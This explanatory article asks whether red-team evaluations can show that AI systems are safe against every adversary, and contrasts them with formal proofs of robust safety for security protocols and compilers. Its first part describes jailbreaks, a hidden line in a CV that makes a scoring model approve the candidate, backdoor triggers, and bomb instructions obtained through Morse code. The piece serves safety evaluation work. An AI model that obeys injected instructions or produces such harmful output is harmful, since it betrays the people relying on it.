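# Robust safety: can evaluation show that an AI system is safe against every adversary?

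## What it means to be safe against every adversary

A system is robustly safe if it satisfies its safety property when combined with any adversary from a stated class, including adversaries nobody has tested. Researchers who study security protocols, the fixed exchanges of messages by which computers establish who is at the other end or agree on a secret key, can define robust safety formally and prove it. Developers of AI systems face a similar question with weaker tools. Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a model. Testers run a set of hostile prompts and score the replies, and the laboratory presents the outcome as evidence that the model is safe enough to release. Such a test consists of finitely many trials, but people want it to support a claim that also covers attackers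 who have not tried anything yet.

The word "robust" often means something weaker than safe against every adversary. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants, calls a system robust if it keeps behaving as intended across a broad range of circumstances, including inputs designed to make it fail. A broad range does not include every circumstance, and most of the difficulty lies in covering the rest.

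### The system, the adversary and the bad event

A company might give its staff an assistant built on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes its replies one fragment at a time. The assistant answers questions, reads employees' email and can send messages. Song and colleagues distinguish the model, which turns inputs into outputs, from the system, which combines one or more models with other parts such as a user interface or a content filter. Robust safety is a claim about the system. A system can be safe even if its model readily produces harmful text, provided the other parts stop that text from doing damage. It can also be unsafe when the model itself behaves well.

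A safety property states that a specified bad event never happens in any run of the system. For the assistant, one such property is that it never sends mail from the employee's inbox to an address the employee has not approved. Another is that it never gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent. A program can check the mail property against a log, but the nerve-agent property needs a judge to decide what counts as usable. Kaur points out that the choice of judge defines the event, so a stricter judge, who flags borderline replies, finds a higher harm rate in the same model.

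The adversary is whatever interacts with the system and may try to bring the bad event about. Sometimes this is the user. A jailbreak is user input that defeats a system's safeguards; the person typing wants the forbidden output and hunts for wording that gets it. In prompt injection the hostile instructions sit in material that the model reads, so the attacker may never touch the system at all. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line of text in the document telling the model to approve it, and the model obeys. (Usage varies. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls this "indirect" prompt injection, because its broader term also covers users who override the developer's instructions.)

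A language model predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it, so it doesn't separate instructions from data as a database can. That separation allowed programmers to fix SQL injection, the older attack in the post's title. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the vulnerability in language models.

An adversary class specifies what an adversary can do, know and spend. NIST lists four capabilities for attacks on generative models: control over some of the training data, the ability to send queries, control over documents or web pages that the model will read, and control over the model's own parameters. Knowledge ranges from everything about the model to almost nothing. If a company's assistant reads staff email, an outsider who can email the staff controls some of what it reads and an employee can query it, but neither can change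 its weights, the numbers set by training. Safety against one class does not imply safety against another. A model might refuse every harmful request that anyone could type and still have no protection against someone who has downloaded its weights. Song and colleagues report that the best current protections against tampering often fail after a few dozen steps of further training on harmful data.

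Stating the property and the class carefully can also make a hard problem tractable. David C passes on a design rule from two software developers that when a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, ordinary software switches off the assistant's ability to send while it reads mail from outside. The model is as easy to fool as before, but no wording in the mail can make the assistant send the inbox anywhere, provided that the switch works and that the hostile text has left the model's context before sending is switched back on. The rule does not help with the nerve-agent property.

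### Whether it misbehaves and whether it could

A safety evaluation tests whether the system misbehaves with its safeguards in place, while a capability evaluation tests whether the model could do the dangerous task if someone got past them. The two are easy to confuse because both may use the same task. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that demonstrating an ability is little evidence of when a system will use it, how reliably it will succeed, or whether its deployment would allow the harm.

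According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers' published safety frameworks commonly require a capability evaluation first. If it shows that the model can give novices meaningful help with, say, a biological weapon, the developer adds safeguards and then assesses the remaining risk, often through red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail. In 2025, several developers added safeguards as a precaution, either because models had triggered early warning tests or because the developers could not rule out that further testing would show a dangerous capability.

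A score of zero on a dangerous task doesn't show that a model is incapable of it, because a model that refuses the task also scores zero. Evaluators must therefore try to bring the ability out, which is called elicitation. If they fail, it is always possible that more effort would have worked. Kaur uses odds to show why a success is stronger evidence than a failure. If a procedure gives a false alarm with probability ε, one reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 1/ε, which is 20 when ε is 5%. When successes are rare, a failure leaves the odds roughly unchanged, however many attempts evaluators make.

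So both kinds of evaluation have difficulty with the word "every", because one must show that no way of asking brings out the ability and the other that no adversary brings about the bad event. Song and colleagues mention a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered only after the release that the system had had this ability, and lacked the safeguard, all along. Song and colleagues judge that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

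### Four claims of rising strength

When a developer calls a system safe, the word may stand for any of these:

1. The system was safe in the runs observed.
2. The system is rarely unsafe on inputs like those tested.
3. The system is safe against every adversary in a stated class.
4. The system is safe against every adversary whatever.

Claim 1 describes only the replies recorded in a log. Language models usually draw their replies partly at random, so a prompt that passed once may fail the next time. Kaur discusses a disclosure about Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, for which testers ran 328 prompts and sampled five replies to each. Four prompts produced a reply scored as more harmful than a standard refusal, and for one flagged prompt the problem appeared in only about half of the replies. A tester who sampled that prompt once would have had a roughly even chance of recording a pass.

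Claim 2 concerns the average case. Ordinary statistical methods can support it, using a sample that represents the inputs of interest and a confidence bound on the failure rate. Most measurement of AI performance works this way. In *NLG Evaluation*, a review of how researchers test text-generating systems, Reiter (2026) argues that safety is harder because it concerns the worst case and behaviour under attack, so evaluators have to look for misbehaviour everywhere, including in unusual cases. His example is a medical model that gives good output 99.9% of the time and harmful output 0.1% of the time. He calls this unacceptable, even though it looks excellent as an average.

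Claim 3 is robust safety. With the letter O for an opponent, the protocol researchers' word for an adversary, it reads:

> for every O in the class, the system combined with O is safe.

A claim that an AI system is safe against every adversary in a class is false if one of them can make it behave unsafely. One working jailbreak therefore refutes the claim for any class that includes the jailbreak's author, even if the system refused ten thousand earlier attempts. Red-teaming is useful because, as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) observes, it finds concrete examples of unsafe behaviour, which the developer can then fix or treat as grounds to stop a deployment. The paper adds that weaknesses can stay hidden even after extensive testing.

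A list of passed tests covers only the adversaries on the list, but the claim covers the whole class. Testing can prove the claim only when the class is small enough to try every member. For example, a tester who tries all 10,000 codes on a four-digit keypad has proved something about every person who enters a single code. There are too many prompts to test this way. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 fragments, there are 10^100 different prompts of just twenty fragments, and an adversary may also hold a long conversation and adjust each message to the last reply. A proof can cover a class of that size because it is based on how the system works and doesn't require checking each member. The argument about the assistant's sending switch was a small, informal example. However, Song and colleagues find that present verification methods cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier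 models.

Claim 4 does not limit adversaries to a stated class, so it is very unlikely to be true. An unrestricted adversary may rewrite the weights, remove the filter or replace the whole assistant with another program. Even if adversaries can't do these things, NIST cites theoretical results which imply that fully robust systems may be mathematically impossible without additional assumptions. Stating those assumptions defines a class of adversaries, which turns claim 4 into claim 3.

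Today's models are already known to be unsafe against some broad classes of adversary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the success rate of attacks on safeguards has been falling but remains relatively high, and that developers still cannot fully prevent their systems from doing even well-known and overtly harmful things. Claim 3 is false for such systems if the class is "anyone who can type" and the property is "no seriously harmful instructions". It is still worth asking whether the claim holds for narrower classes, narrower properties and systems with better protective components around the model.

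### One input in a million

A toy example shows how far apart the average case and the worst case can be. Suppose that a system accepts a million possible inputs and fails on exactly one of them, every time. A tester draws 10,000 inputs at random, each draw independent of the others. The chance that all of them miss the bad input is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.01) ≈ 0.99.

The test has about a 99% chance of missing the fault. The tester would need about 693,000 draws for a 50% chance of finding it, and about three million for a 95% chance. An adversary who knows the input always succeeds on the first attempt.

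The system's failure rate is one in a million on random inputs and 100% against this adversary, and both figures are correct. An attack success rate therefore describes a system together with a way of attacking it. Kaur makes the same point about harm rates in general, which change with the attack procedure or the scoring rule even when the model stays the same. The average does matter for some purposes. If the service handles ten million random requests a day, it will fail about ten times a day even without an adversary.

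An adversary might know the bad input because they planted it. NIST describes backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with the training so that a chosen pattern in the input triggers a chosen behaviour. If the pattern is arbitrary enough, outsiders can hardly do better than guess it, while the attacker already knows it.

More often the adversary has to search for failures, and a guided search can take far fewer tries than random testing. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) measured the difference on two simulated tasks, driving a car and making a humanoid body walk. The researchers trained a model to predict how likely a given situation was to end in failure and used it to guide the search. This method found failures with 198 times fewer samples than random testing in one task and 3,100 times fewer in the other. With random testing, reliably finding even one failure could take more resources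 than training the system. If the larger factor held for the toy system, which nothing guarantees, a search that takes a million tries on average would take about 320. The reduction depends on failures leaving some trace in the situations around them, and a well-made backdoor may leave none.

### What a clean test leaves open

In the toy example, the tester had too few trials. This is the mildest of three gaps between a clean test and claim 3, because the tester can narrow it by running as many more trials as the budget allows.

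Running more trials doesn't help if the test inputs are unlike those in deployment. Kaur describes a case where all the harmful behaviour sits in one region of inputs, which the test almost never samples and deployment almost always enters. A test of practically any size can then find no failures, even though the deployed system fails nearly all the time. Ruling this out requires assuming some link between the two sets of inputs, and that assumption needs its own support. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of shared wording, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how close the test prompts are to real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that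 could settle it. The tested system may also differ from the deployed one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a safeguard may never have been tested with the permissions and components present in deployment. For example, testers who try the company's assistant without an inbox learn little about prompt injection by email.

Some adversaries choose their attack after seeing the system. Even a perfect sample of last month's attacks can mislead here, because attackers switch to another phrasing when one is blocked. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases because there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack". Kaur describes a corresponding fault in models, which may learn to refuse particular wordings without learning to avoid the harm behind them; published attacks have succeeded by changing the tense or language of a request. NIST therefore wants researchers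 who propose a defence to try to break it themselves. That work is difficult and slow, and many new defences have looked very powerful until someone tried a kind of attack their inventors had not foreseen.

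## Robust safety in protocol verification: the definition and how it is proved

Designers of security protocols have also missed attacks, even though a protocol may consist of only three short messages. *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers* (Needham and Schroeder, 1978) proposed a way for two users of a network to verify each other's identity. Seventeen years later, *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) showed how an intruder could use this protocol to impersonate someone else. The attack doesn't require a stolen key or a weakness in the encryption.

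### An attack that was on nobody's list

The protocol uses public-key encryption. Every user has a public key, which anyone may look up, and a matching secret key. Anyone can encrypt a message with Bob's public key, but only Bob can decrypt it. The protocol also uses nonces, random numbers that a user generates for a single run. Write {X}Kb for X encrypted with Bob's public key, and Na for Alice's nonce. Apart from the messages that fetch the public keys, the protocol is:

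1. Alice → Bob: {Na, Alice}Kb
2. Bob → Alice: {Na, Nb}Ka
3. Alice → Bob: {Nb}Kb

When Na comes back, Alice concludes that she is talking to Bob, because only Bob could have decrypted her first message. Bob likewise concludes that whoever returns Nb is Alice, because only she could have decrypted his reply.

Bob's reasoning has a hole in it. Suppose that the intruder is an ordinary user of the network, with a key pair of their own (public key Ki), and that Alice happens to start a session with them. The intruder uses her session to open another one with Bob:

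1. Alice → intruder: {Na, Alice}Ki
2. Intruder, posing as Alice → Bob: {Na, Alice}Kb
3. Bob → Alice, but the intruder intercepts it: {Na, Nb}Ka
4. Intruder → Alice: {Na, Nb}Ka
5. Alice → intruder: {Nb}Ki
6. Intruder, posing as Alice → Bob: {Nb}Kb

The intruder cannot read Bob's reply, so they forward it unchanged to Alice, who expects a message of exactly this form from the intruder at this point. She decrypts it and sends Nb back to the intruder, who passes it on to Bob. Bob now believes that Alice has opened a session with him. He was right that only Alice could decrypt his reply, but she did so during her session with the intruder. Lowe points out that if Bob is a bank and accepts the two nonces as proof of identity in later messages, the intruder can request a £1,000 transfer in Alice's name.

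To repair the protocol, Bob adds his own name to his reply, which becomes {Bob, Na, Nb}Ka. Alice expects the intruder's name there, so she rejects the reply when the intruder forwards it.

Testing the protocol against known attacks would not have revealed this one. Denning and Sacco had already found that the protocol gave no assurance that the public keys were current, so an intruder might replay old ones whose secret keys had leaked. Timestamps could fix this. But Lowe's attack works even if Alice and Bob hold the right keys from the start, so a version with timestamps would have passed the test and still allowed impersonation.

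Lowe conjectured that his repaired protocol was safe against all attacks that don't depend on the encryption method. In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (1996), he supported the conjecture using FDR, a model checker, which searches a system's possible behaviours for a violation. FDR had found the attack on the original protocol, but it found none on the repaired one in a system with few participants. Lowe then proved that if this small system is secure, so is a system of any size.

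### An adversary who controls the network

Lowe's intruder can intercept any message, send new ones and replay ciphertexts they cannot read, but cannot guess a nonce or decrypt without the key. Researchers call this the Dolev–Yao adversary, after Dolev and Yao (1983). *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* describes a "saboteur" with much the same powers. The saboteur can obtain every message on the network. They are also a legitimate user, so they and other users can start conversations with each other. Dolev and Yao treated the encryption as unbreakable. They wanted an exact model because "informal arguments that assert the security for a protocol are prone to errors".

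Their examples show this. In the first, Alice sends Bob a secret M encrypted with his key, along with her unencrypted name, and Bob confirms receipt by returning M encrypted with the sender's key. The saboteur intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with their own and forwards it to Bob. Bob then returns M encrypted with the saboteur's key, which the saboteur can decrypt. A second version encrypts Alice's name together with M, and Dolev and Yao prove it secure.

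The third version adds another layer of encryption. Alice encrypts M, attaches her name and encrypts the result again, and Bob replies in the same way. The extra layer makes the protocol breakable, because the name now sits outside the inner layer, where the saboteur can attach their own. The saboteur takes Bob's reply, adds their name, encrypts the whole with Alice's key and sends it to her as if it were a new secret. Alice follows the rules, strips the layers off and returns the contents in a form that the saboteur can read. By doing this twice, the saboteur gets M.

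Dolev and Yao showed that a protocol using only layers of encryption and decryption is secure against every saboteur in the model if and only if it meets two conditions. Its messages must always keep at least one layer of the two users' encryption, and no user may apply their own decryption in making a reply without also applying their own encryption. Bob breaks the second condition in the first example, because he decrypts M and encrypts it again only with the sender's key. A designer can check both conditions by reading the protocol. Most protocols of practical interest also compare names or nonces, so this test does not cover them. Dolev and Yao gave an algorithm for protocols that attach and check names, but a more general method needed a richer language for describing protocols and a way to state what each one is meant to achieve.

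### Begin-events, end-events and safety

In *Authenticity by Typing for Security Protocols*, Gordon and Jeffrey (2002) write the protocol as a program in the spi-calculus, a small language that Abadi and Gordon designed for this purpose. A program in this language is called a process. It can send and receive messages, encrypt and decrypt them, compare them, generate fresh names and run several processes at once. P | Q means that P and Q run side by side. Names stand for channels, keys and nonces, and no process can guess a fresh name that another has generated. The Dolev–Yao assumption about encryption is part of the language, because its only instruction for decrypting a message requires the key.

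To say what the protocol should achieve, they use correspondence assertions, a method due to Woo and Lam. The designer adds markers to the program. The sender performs a begin-event labelled M just before sending M, and the receiver performs an end-event labelled M after accepting M. The markers send nothing and change nothing else in the program's behaviour. Safety then has a short definition:

> A process is safe if, in every run, each end-event has its own earlier begin-event with the same label.

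The words "its own" mean that the events have to be counted. Using "begin L" and "end L" for the two instructions:

- begin L, then end L: safe.
- begin L, then end L, then end L: unsafe, because the second end-event has no begin-event left.
- begin L, then begin L, then end L: safe.
- begin L side by side with end L: unsafe, because in some runs the end-event comes first.

The property allows a begin-event with no matching end-event, so an attacker who destroys every message on the network does not violate it. Correspondence assertions are about authenticity, and guaranteeing that messages arrive would require a different property. Gordon and Pucella explain in *Validating a Web Service Security Abstraction by Typing* that if the assertion fails, an attacker can make Bob think a message comes from Alice when somebody has altered, forged or replayed it.

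Whether a run counts as safe depends on what the event labels include. In Lowe's attack, Alice starts a session with the intruder, and Bob finishes a session he believes is with Alice. If the labels name both parties, Alice performs "begin: Alice to intruder" and Bob performs "end: Alice to Bob". Bob's end-event has no matching begin-event, so the run is correctly classed as unsafe. If the label were only "Alice starts a session", the two events would match and the same run would count as safe. A proof establishes the property the designer wrote down, which may be weaker than the one they intended.

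### Adding the opponent

The definition of robust safety adds one more process:

> A process P is robustly safe if P | O is safe for every opponent O.

This is claim 3 from the list above, with the class of opponents stated exactly. An opponent may be any spi-calculus program, of any length, that meets two conditions Gordon and Jeffrey call mild.

The first is that opponents perform no begin- or end-events. Without this rule, no process could be robustly safe, because an opponent consisting of the single instruction "end x" would make every process unsafe. The rule prevents the opponent from adding to the record of events used to decide whether a run was safe, but it doesn't restrict what the opponent does with the messages.

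The second condition concerns types, the labels a programming language uses to track what kind of data each thing is. Gordon and Jeffrey's proof method requires the honest program to obey certain typing rules. Opponents need not obey them, because an attacker's code does not have to pass a type-checker. In the formal definition, the only type that may occur in an opponent is Un, for untrusted data, and the rules place no restrictions on data of that type.

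Gordon and Jeffrey take the word "robust" from Grumberg and Long's 1994 work on verifying systems part by part, where it describes a property that still holds when the system runs alongside an arbitrary environment. The opponent is such an environment. It shares the public network with the honest program but does not hold the keys that the honest program generates for itself.

### One message, accepted twice

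Gordon and Jeffrey's running example is about as small as a protocol can be. Alice and Bob share a secret key K, which both encrypts and decrypts, and Alice sends Bob a message:

1. Alice performs begin M.
2. Alice → Bob: {M}K
3. Bob performs end M.

Alice can do this any number of times, with a new message each time, and Bob's program handles every ciphertext that arrives. The protocol is safe on its own because nothing in it duplicates a message.

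This protocol is not robustly safe. An opponent can break it with three instructions: receive a message from the network, send it, and send it again. Alice performs begin M and sends {M}K, which the opponent receives and sends twice. Bob decrypts both copies and performs end M after each, so if M is an order to pay £100, he pays £200. The run contains two end-events but only one begin-event, and the opponent never learns M or K.

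This fault causes a failure only when a third program takes part, so nobody would find it by running Alice's and Bob's programs together, however often.

The standard repair is a nonce. Bob speaks first:

1. Alice performs begin M.
2. Bob → Alice: N
3. Alice → Bob: {M, N}K
4. Bob performs end M, if the nonce inside the ciphertext is the one he sent.

Bob makes a fresh nonce for each message he is willing to receive, and compares it with an incoming nonce only once. A second copy of the ciphertext now carries an old nonce, so Bob's program does not accept it.

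An opponent could also send Bob's nonce to Alice twice, so that she answers with two different messages, {M1, N}K and {M2, N}K. Alice then performs two begin-events, but Bob accepts at most one of the messages and discards the nonce, so the run is still safe. Gordon and Jeffrey say that a direct proof of robust safety is possible here but tricky, because it has to deal with all possible attackers. They designed their type system to avoid such direct proofs.

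### How the check treats the honest program

A type-checker reads a program without running it and rejects it if it uses data in a way that the data's type does not allow. In Gordon and Jeffrey's system the checker also calculates an effect for each part of the program. The effect is an upper bound on the end-events that this part may perform without an earlier begin-event of its own. Repetitions count, so an effect can contain "end M" twice. The main rules are:

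- An instruction "end M" adds one end M to the effect of whatever follows it.
- An instruction "begin M" removes one end M, if there is one.
- The effect of two processes side by side is the sum of their effects.
- A process that repeats indefinitely must have an empty effect.

By these rules, "begin M, then end M" has an empty effect. If the two instructions run in parallel, the effect is end M, because begin M is not guaranteed to run first.

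The flawed protocol fails this check. Bob's program repeats, so its effect should be empty, but it performs end M and contains nothing to cancel it. Alice's begin-event does not cancel Bob's end-event, because her program runs alongside his.

In the repaired protocol, the nonce connects Alice's program to Bob's. Before Alice encrypts, her program performs one extra instruction, a "cast", which gives Bob's nonce a new type, Nonce(end M), without changing the nonce itself. A nonce of this type shows that somebody has performed begin M, and it allows whoever checks it to perform end M once. In the calculation, the cast adds end M to Alice's effect, so she can perform the cast only if an earlier begin M offsets that end M. Bob's check of the nonce removes end M from his effect.

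A receipt is useful only if Bob can't use it twice, so each check of a nonce N also adds an item "check N" to the effect. The instruction that creates N removes only one such item, so a program that checks the same nonce twice has one left over and fails.

The table shows the calculation for a single message, from each program's last instruction back to its first. It omits instructions that do not change the effect.

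| Program | Instruction | Effect from this instruction onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | send {M, N}K | empty |
| Alice | cast N to Nonce(end M) | end M |
| Alice | begin M | empty |
| Bob | end M | end M |
| Bob | check N | check N |
| Bob | create N | empty |

Bob also has to know that a nonce he finds in a ciphertext is a receipt for the message beside it. The type of the key K ensures this by allowing K to encrypt only a pair of a message M and a nonce of type Nonce(end M). Both honest programs follow this rule, and the opponent never obtains K, so anything Bob decrypts with K is such a pair. Both programs therefore have empty effects, and so does the whole system.

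### How one check covers every opponent

So far the calculation concerns only the honest program. Gordon and Jeffrey need three more facts to extend the result to every opponent.

Every opponent passes the check with an empty effect. The proof gives the type Un, for untrusted data, to every name the opponent has at the start. The rules let a process send, receive, pair, split, encrypt and decrypt data of this type without restriction, and the results also have type Un. Apart from begin- and end-events, the language has only a dozen kinds of process, and the rules let each of them work with untrusted data. Any program built from these passes, whatever its length, and its effect is empty because it contains no end-events. The proof is by induction on how programs are put together, so it examines only a dozen cases, whereas a tester would face infinitely many opponents. The typed analysis also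 covers attackers who make no effort to follow the rules, because the rules are so loose that every attacker in the calculus satisfies them.

The system and the opponent running in parallel, P | O, also have an empty effect, because the combined effect is the sum of their separate effects and both are empty. This requires everything the two processes share, such as the network, to have type Un in the honest program as well, so the designer has to treat whatever the opponent can touch as public.

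A process with an empty effect is safe. The argument follows a run one step at a time and shows that what remains of the program after each step still passes the check. Most steps leave the total of outstanding end-events unchanged or reduce it. A begin M step may raise it by one end M. An end M step can happen only if the effect includes end M, and it uses that item up. For every label and every run, then,

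> begins in the run + ends outstanding at the start ≥ ends in the run + ends outstanding afterwards.

"Outstanding" end-events are those in the effect, including any that unchecked nonces still carry. When the effect is empty at the start, the second term is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so the run contains at least as many begin-events as end-events with that label. The same holds if the run stops at any earlier point, so every end-event has its own earlier begin-event.

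The proof needs extra care when an opponent sends Alice the same nonce twice. After she casts it twice, the nonce has three types at once, as untrusted data, a receipt for M1 and a receipt for M2. Gordon and Jeffrey let a name gain types during a run, and they prove that the inequality still holds because Bob checks each nonce at most once.

These facts hold for the type system as a whole, so Gordon and Jeffrey had to prove them only once. For a new protocol, the designer works out the types and runs the checker on the honest program. The checker does not search through possible attacks, and the result holds for opponents of any size. According to Gordon and Jeffrey, model checkers are automatic but usually limit the size of the protocol or the opponent, while most theorem-proving methods avoid such limits but require long work by experts. They compare their method with an earlier proof,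 by Abadi and Gordon, for a version of Wide Mouth Frog, a protocol for agreeing on keys. That proof depended on an elaborate invariant. Typing the same protocol took considerably less time, and the result holds for any number of participants and sessions.

### When a safe protocol fails the check

A checking method is sound if everything it passes has the property, and complete if it passes everything that has the property. Gordon and Jeffrey's type system is sound but not complete. A pass therefore proves robust safety, while a failure can mean either that the protocol has a flaw or that the rules are too coarse to prove it safe.

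Sometimes a failure shows where the flaw is. Woo and Lam's protocol lets Alice prove her identity to Bob with the help of a trusted server. Gordon and Jeffrey found that they could not even write types for two of its messages. The nonce in the server's message to Bob has to establish "Alice authenticates to Bob", but the message doesn't contain Alice's name, and a message from Alice likewise omits Bob's. Other researchers had already discovered both omissions, one after the other. With only the first repaired, Alice could start a session with Charlie and an intruder could use it to convince Bob that she was authenticating to him. This is very close to Lowe's attack on Needham–Schroeder, and the fix is again to add the missing name to the message.

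The Otway–Rees protocol, another scheme for exchanging keys, fails because Gordon and Jeffrey's rules can't handle the way it uses nonces, though they know of no fault in the protocol itself. The rules handle only nonces that are sent unencrypted and returned encrypted, whereas Otway–Rees keeps its nonces secret and uses them to stand for the participants' names. A simplified version that Abadi and Needham had suggested passes. The designer of a protocol like this can change it until it passes, or look for another method of proof.

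Haack and Jeffrey write in *Pattern-Matching Spi-Calculus* that type systems for interesting languages always "fail to type-check some safe programs". Researchers can still extend a type system to accept more safe protocols, though each extension needs its own proof of soundness. The first system covered only encryption with shared keys, so it could not handle Needham–Schroeder. In *Types and Effects for Asymmetric Cryptographic Protocols* (2002), Gordon and Jeffrey extended it to public keys and to nonces sent in encrypted form, and their worked examples include Needham–Schroeder with Lowe's repair. Haack and Jeffrey later added nested operations, such as signing a message and then encrypting the signed version.

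### Attacks that the calculus cannot express

The soundness theorem covers only opponents that can be written in the spi-calculus. In the calculus, a process can only copy a ciphertext, pass it on, or open it with the key. A real attacker might also change some of the ciphertext's bits, exploit a weakness in the encryption algorithm, or time how long Bob's computer takes to decrypt the message. The theorem does not rule out these attacks, because no process in the calculus can carry them out.

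Gordon and Jeffrey also assume a fixed division between honest participants and a dishonest opponent, and they do not consider keys that leak over time. The definition must be extended to cover participants whom an attacker takes over.

Later work has connected the idealised encryption to real algorithms. *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks* (Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner, 2008) constructs a library of idealised cryptographic operations that a designer can use much as in the Dolev–Yao model, and a real implementation that it proves secure against active attackers. The paper uses the library to prove that Needham–Schroeder with Lowe's repair is secure, and notes that earlier proofs of this had relied on "unfounded abstractions from cryptography". Cryptographic proofs of this kind generally replace the assumption that nobody can break the encryption with narrower ones, such as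 that certain mathematical problems take too long to solve.

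## Robust safety beyond protocols: compromised parts, compiled code and AI agents

Gordon and Jeffrey draw a fixed line between honest programs and the opponent. That line moves when an attacker steals one server's keys or takes over one employee's laptop, because that part of the system then becomes part of the opponent. Few systems stay robustly safe after such a loss, because most rely on each of their parts for something. In *A Type Discipline for Authorization in Distributed Systems*, Fournet, Gordon and Maffeis (2007) worked out which failures a designer has to accept when part of the system is compromised, and which still count as faults.

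### When the attacker owns part of the system

Their example is an online music store. A user orders songs through a proxy, a device that keeps a register of users, and the store decides whether to send each song. The policy is:

> A user may download a song if the proxy confirms that the user is registered and the user has ordered the song.

The user encrypts the order with a key shared only with the proxy and sends it to the proxy, which then sends the store a signed message. The designer marks the program with statements, such as "this user has ordered this song", and expectations, such as "this user may download this song", instead of begin- and end-events. The program is safe if, in every run, each expectation follows logically from the policy and the statements made so far. The system is robustly safe as long as the attacker knows neither the shared key nor the proxy's signing key.

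Now suppose the attacker takes over one participant and learns its secrets. An attacker who controls the user's computer can use the shared key to fake an order. An attacker who controls the proxy can sign the message to the store without receiving an order. Either way, the store sends a song that the user never ordered.

The designer has to accept the attack through the user's computer, because the policy relies on the user's word about orders. The attack through the proxy is a fault, because the policy relies on the proxy only for registration, while in practice the store also trusts it about orders. Anyone who read the policy would therefore underestimate the damage a stolen proxy could do. The designer can change the protocol so that the store no longer depends on the proxy for orders, or add a rule to the policy giving the proxy authority over them.

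Fournet and colleagues turn this into a definition. A principal is a person, computer or service that takes part in the system.

> A system is safe despite compromised principals if, whichever set of principals is compromised, it is robustly safe when the attacker knows all their secrets and the policy treats them as having made every possible statement.

Under the last clause, failures that the policy already allows for don't count as violations. If the set contains only the user, the order counts as made and the store's expectation holds. If it contains only the proxy, the registration counts but the order is missing, so the expectation fails and the check exposes the hidden dependency. The definition covers all eight possible sets of the three principals. Fournet and colleagues show how to prove the property with a type system, much as Gordon and Jeffrey did for robust safety.

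### From a model of the program to its source code

All these proofs concern a protocol written in a small calculus. Programmers then write the real software in another language and may make mistakes that the calculus version doesn't contain. In *Refinement Types for Secure Implementations*, Bengtson, Bhargavan and colleagues checked the source code instead. Their tool, F7, checks programs written in F#, a general-purpose programming language.

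A refinement type is an ordinary type with a logical condition attached, such as "a whole number x such that x > 0" or "a text s such that Alice sent s". The programmer annotates the code with "assume C", which adds the formula C to an imaginary log, and "assert C", which succeeds if C follows from the formulas in the log. A program is safe if no assertion can ever fail. In a message protocol, Alice's program would assume "Alice sent M" before sending M, and Bob's program would assert the same formula after accepting it. Unlike a begin-event, a formula in the log is never used up, so this assertion alone would not detect that Bob had accepted the same message twice.

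F7 derives the logical conditions the program must meet and passes them to an automatic theorem prover. Like Gordon and Jeffrey's system, it covers arbitrary attackers through the type Un, but its attackers can also take over any number of participants.

An earlier method extracted a model from F# code automatically and gave it to ProVerif, a program that analyses protocols. According to Bengtson and colleagues, the analysis became slow and unpredictable beyond a few hundred lines. A run could take days, and a trivial change to the code could stop it from finishing. F7 checks each part of a program against a description of the others, so it scales better, but programmers have to write annotations.

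Two gaps remain between the checked code and the running program. F7 checks the program against an idealised version of its cryptographic library, but users run it with a real one. An ordinary compiler also translates the source, and attackers can interact with the compiled code in ways that F# doesn't allow.

### What a compiler has to preserve

A program's context is the code that surrounds it, such as the browser that uses a cryptographic library. In the worst case, the context is the opponent. A source-level context must follow the rules of the source language, but a target-level context, written in the lower-level language that the compiler produces, can do things those rules forbid.

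*Robustly-Safe Compilation, or Efficient Secure Compilation* (Patrignani and Garg, 2018) gives the example of a function that charges a payment card. For amounts over 10 euros, the function requires a PIN before it changes the balance. A caller who has to use the function as written cannot avoid the PIN, but an attacker working in machine code may be able to jump straight to the instruction after the check.

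A robustly safe compiler rules this out for every program and every safety property. Write P↓ for the compiled form of program P, and C[P] for P combined with context C. The criterion, as Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2018) state it in *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction*, is:

> For every program P and every safety property π, if C_S[P] satisfies π for every source-level context C_S, then C_T[P↓] satisfies π for every target-level context C_T.

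A variant of one of their examples shows what the compiler has to add. A function receives a truth value and outputs 0 for true and 1 for false. Whatever a source-level caller does, the function never outputs 42. The target language has only numbers, so the compiler represents true as 0 and false as 1. The whole function then shrinks to "output x", which is correct for both legal inputs. But a target-level caller can pass 42, and the function will output it. The compiler therefore has to insert a check:

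> if x < 2, output x; otherwise stop.

Tests with ordinary callers would never show that the check was missing. Abate and colleagues describe a compiler that handles all legal inputs correctly but adds code that outputs 42 when a caller passes 3 or more. The compiler satisfies several standard definitions of compiler correctness because those definitions consider only callers that behave like source-level ones.

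To prove that a compiler is robustly safe, researchers can use an equivalent condition that doesn't mention safety properties:

> Whenever C_T[P↓] can produce a finite sequence of events, some source-level context C_S makes C_S[P] produce the same sequence.

For any low-level attack, the proof constructs a source-level attacker with the same effect. If the source program is safe against all source-level attackers, this one cannot cause a bad event, so the low-level attack cannot either. In the example, passing 42 to the checked function makes it stop without output, and a source-level attacker can produce the same result by never calling the function.

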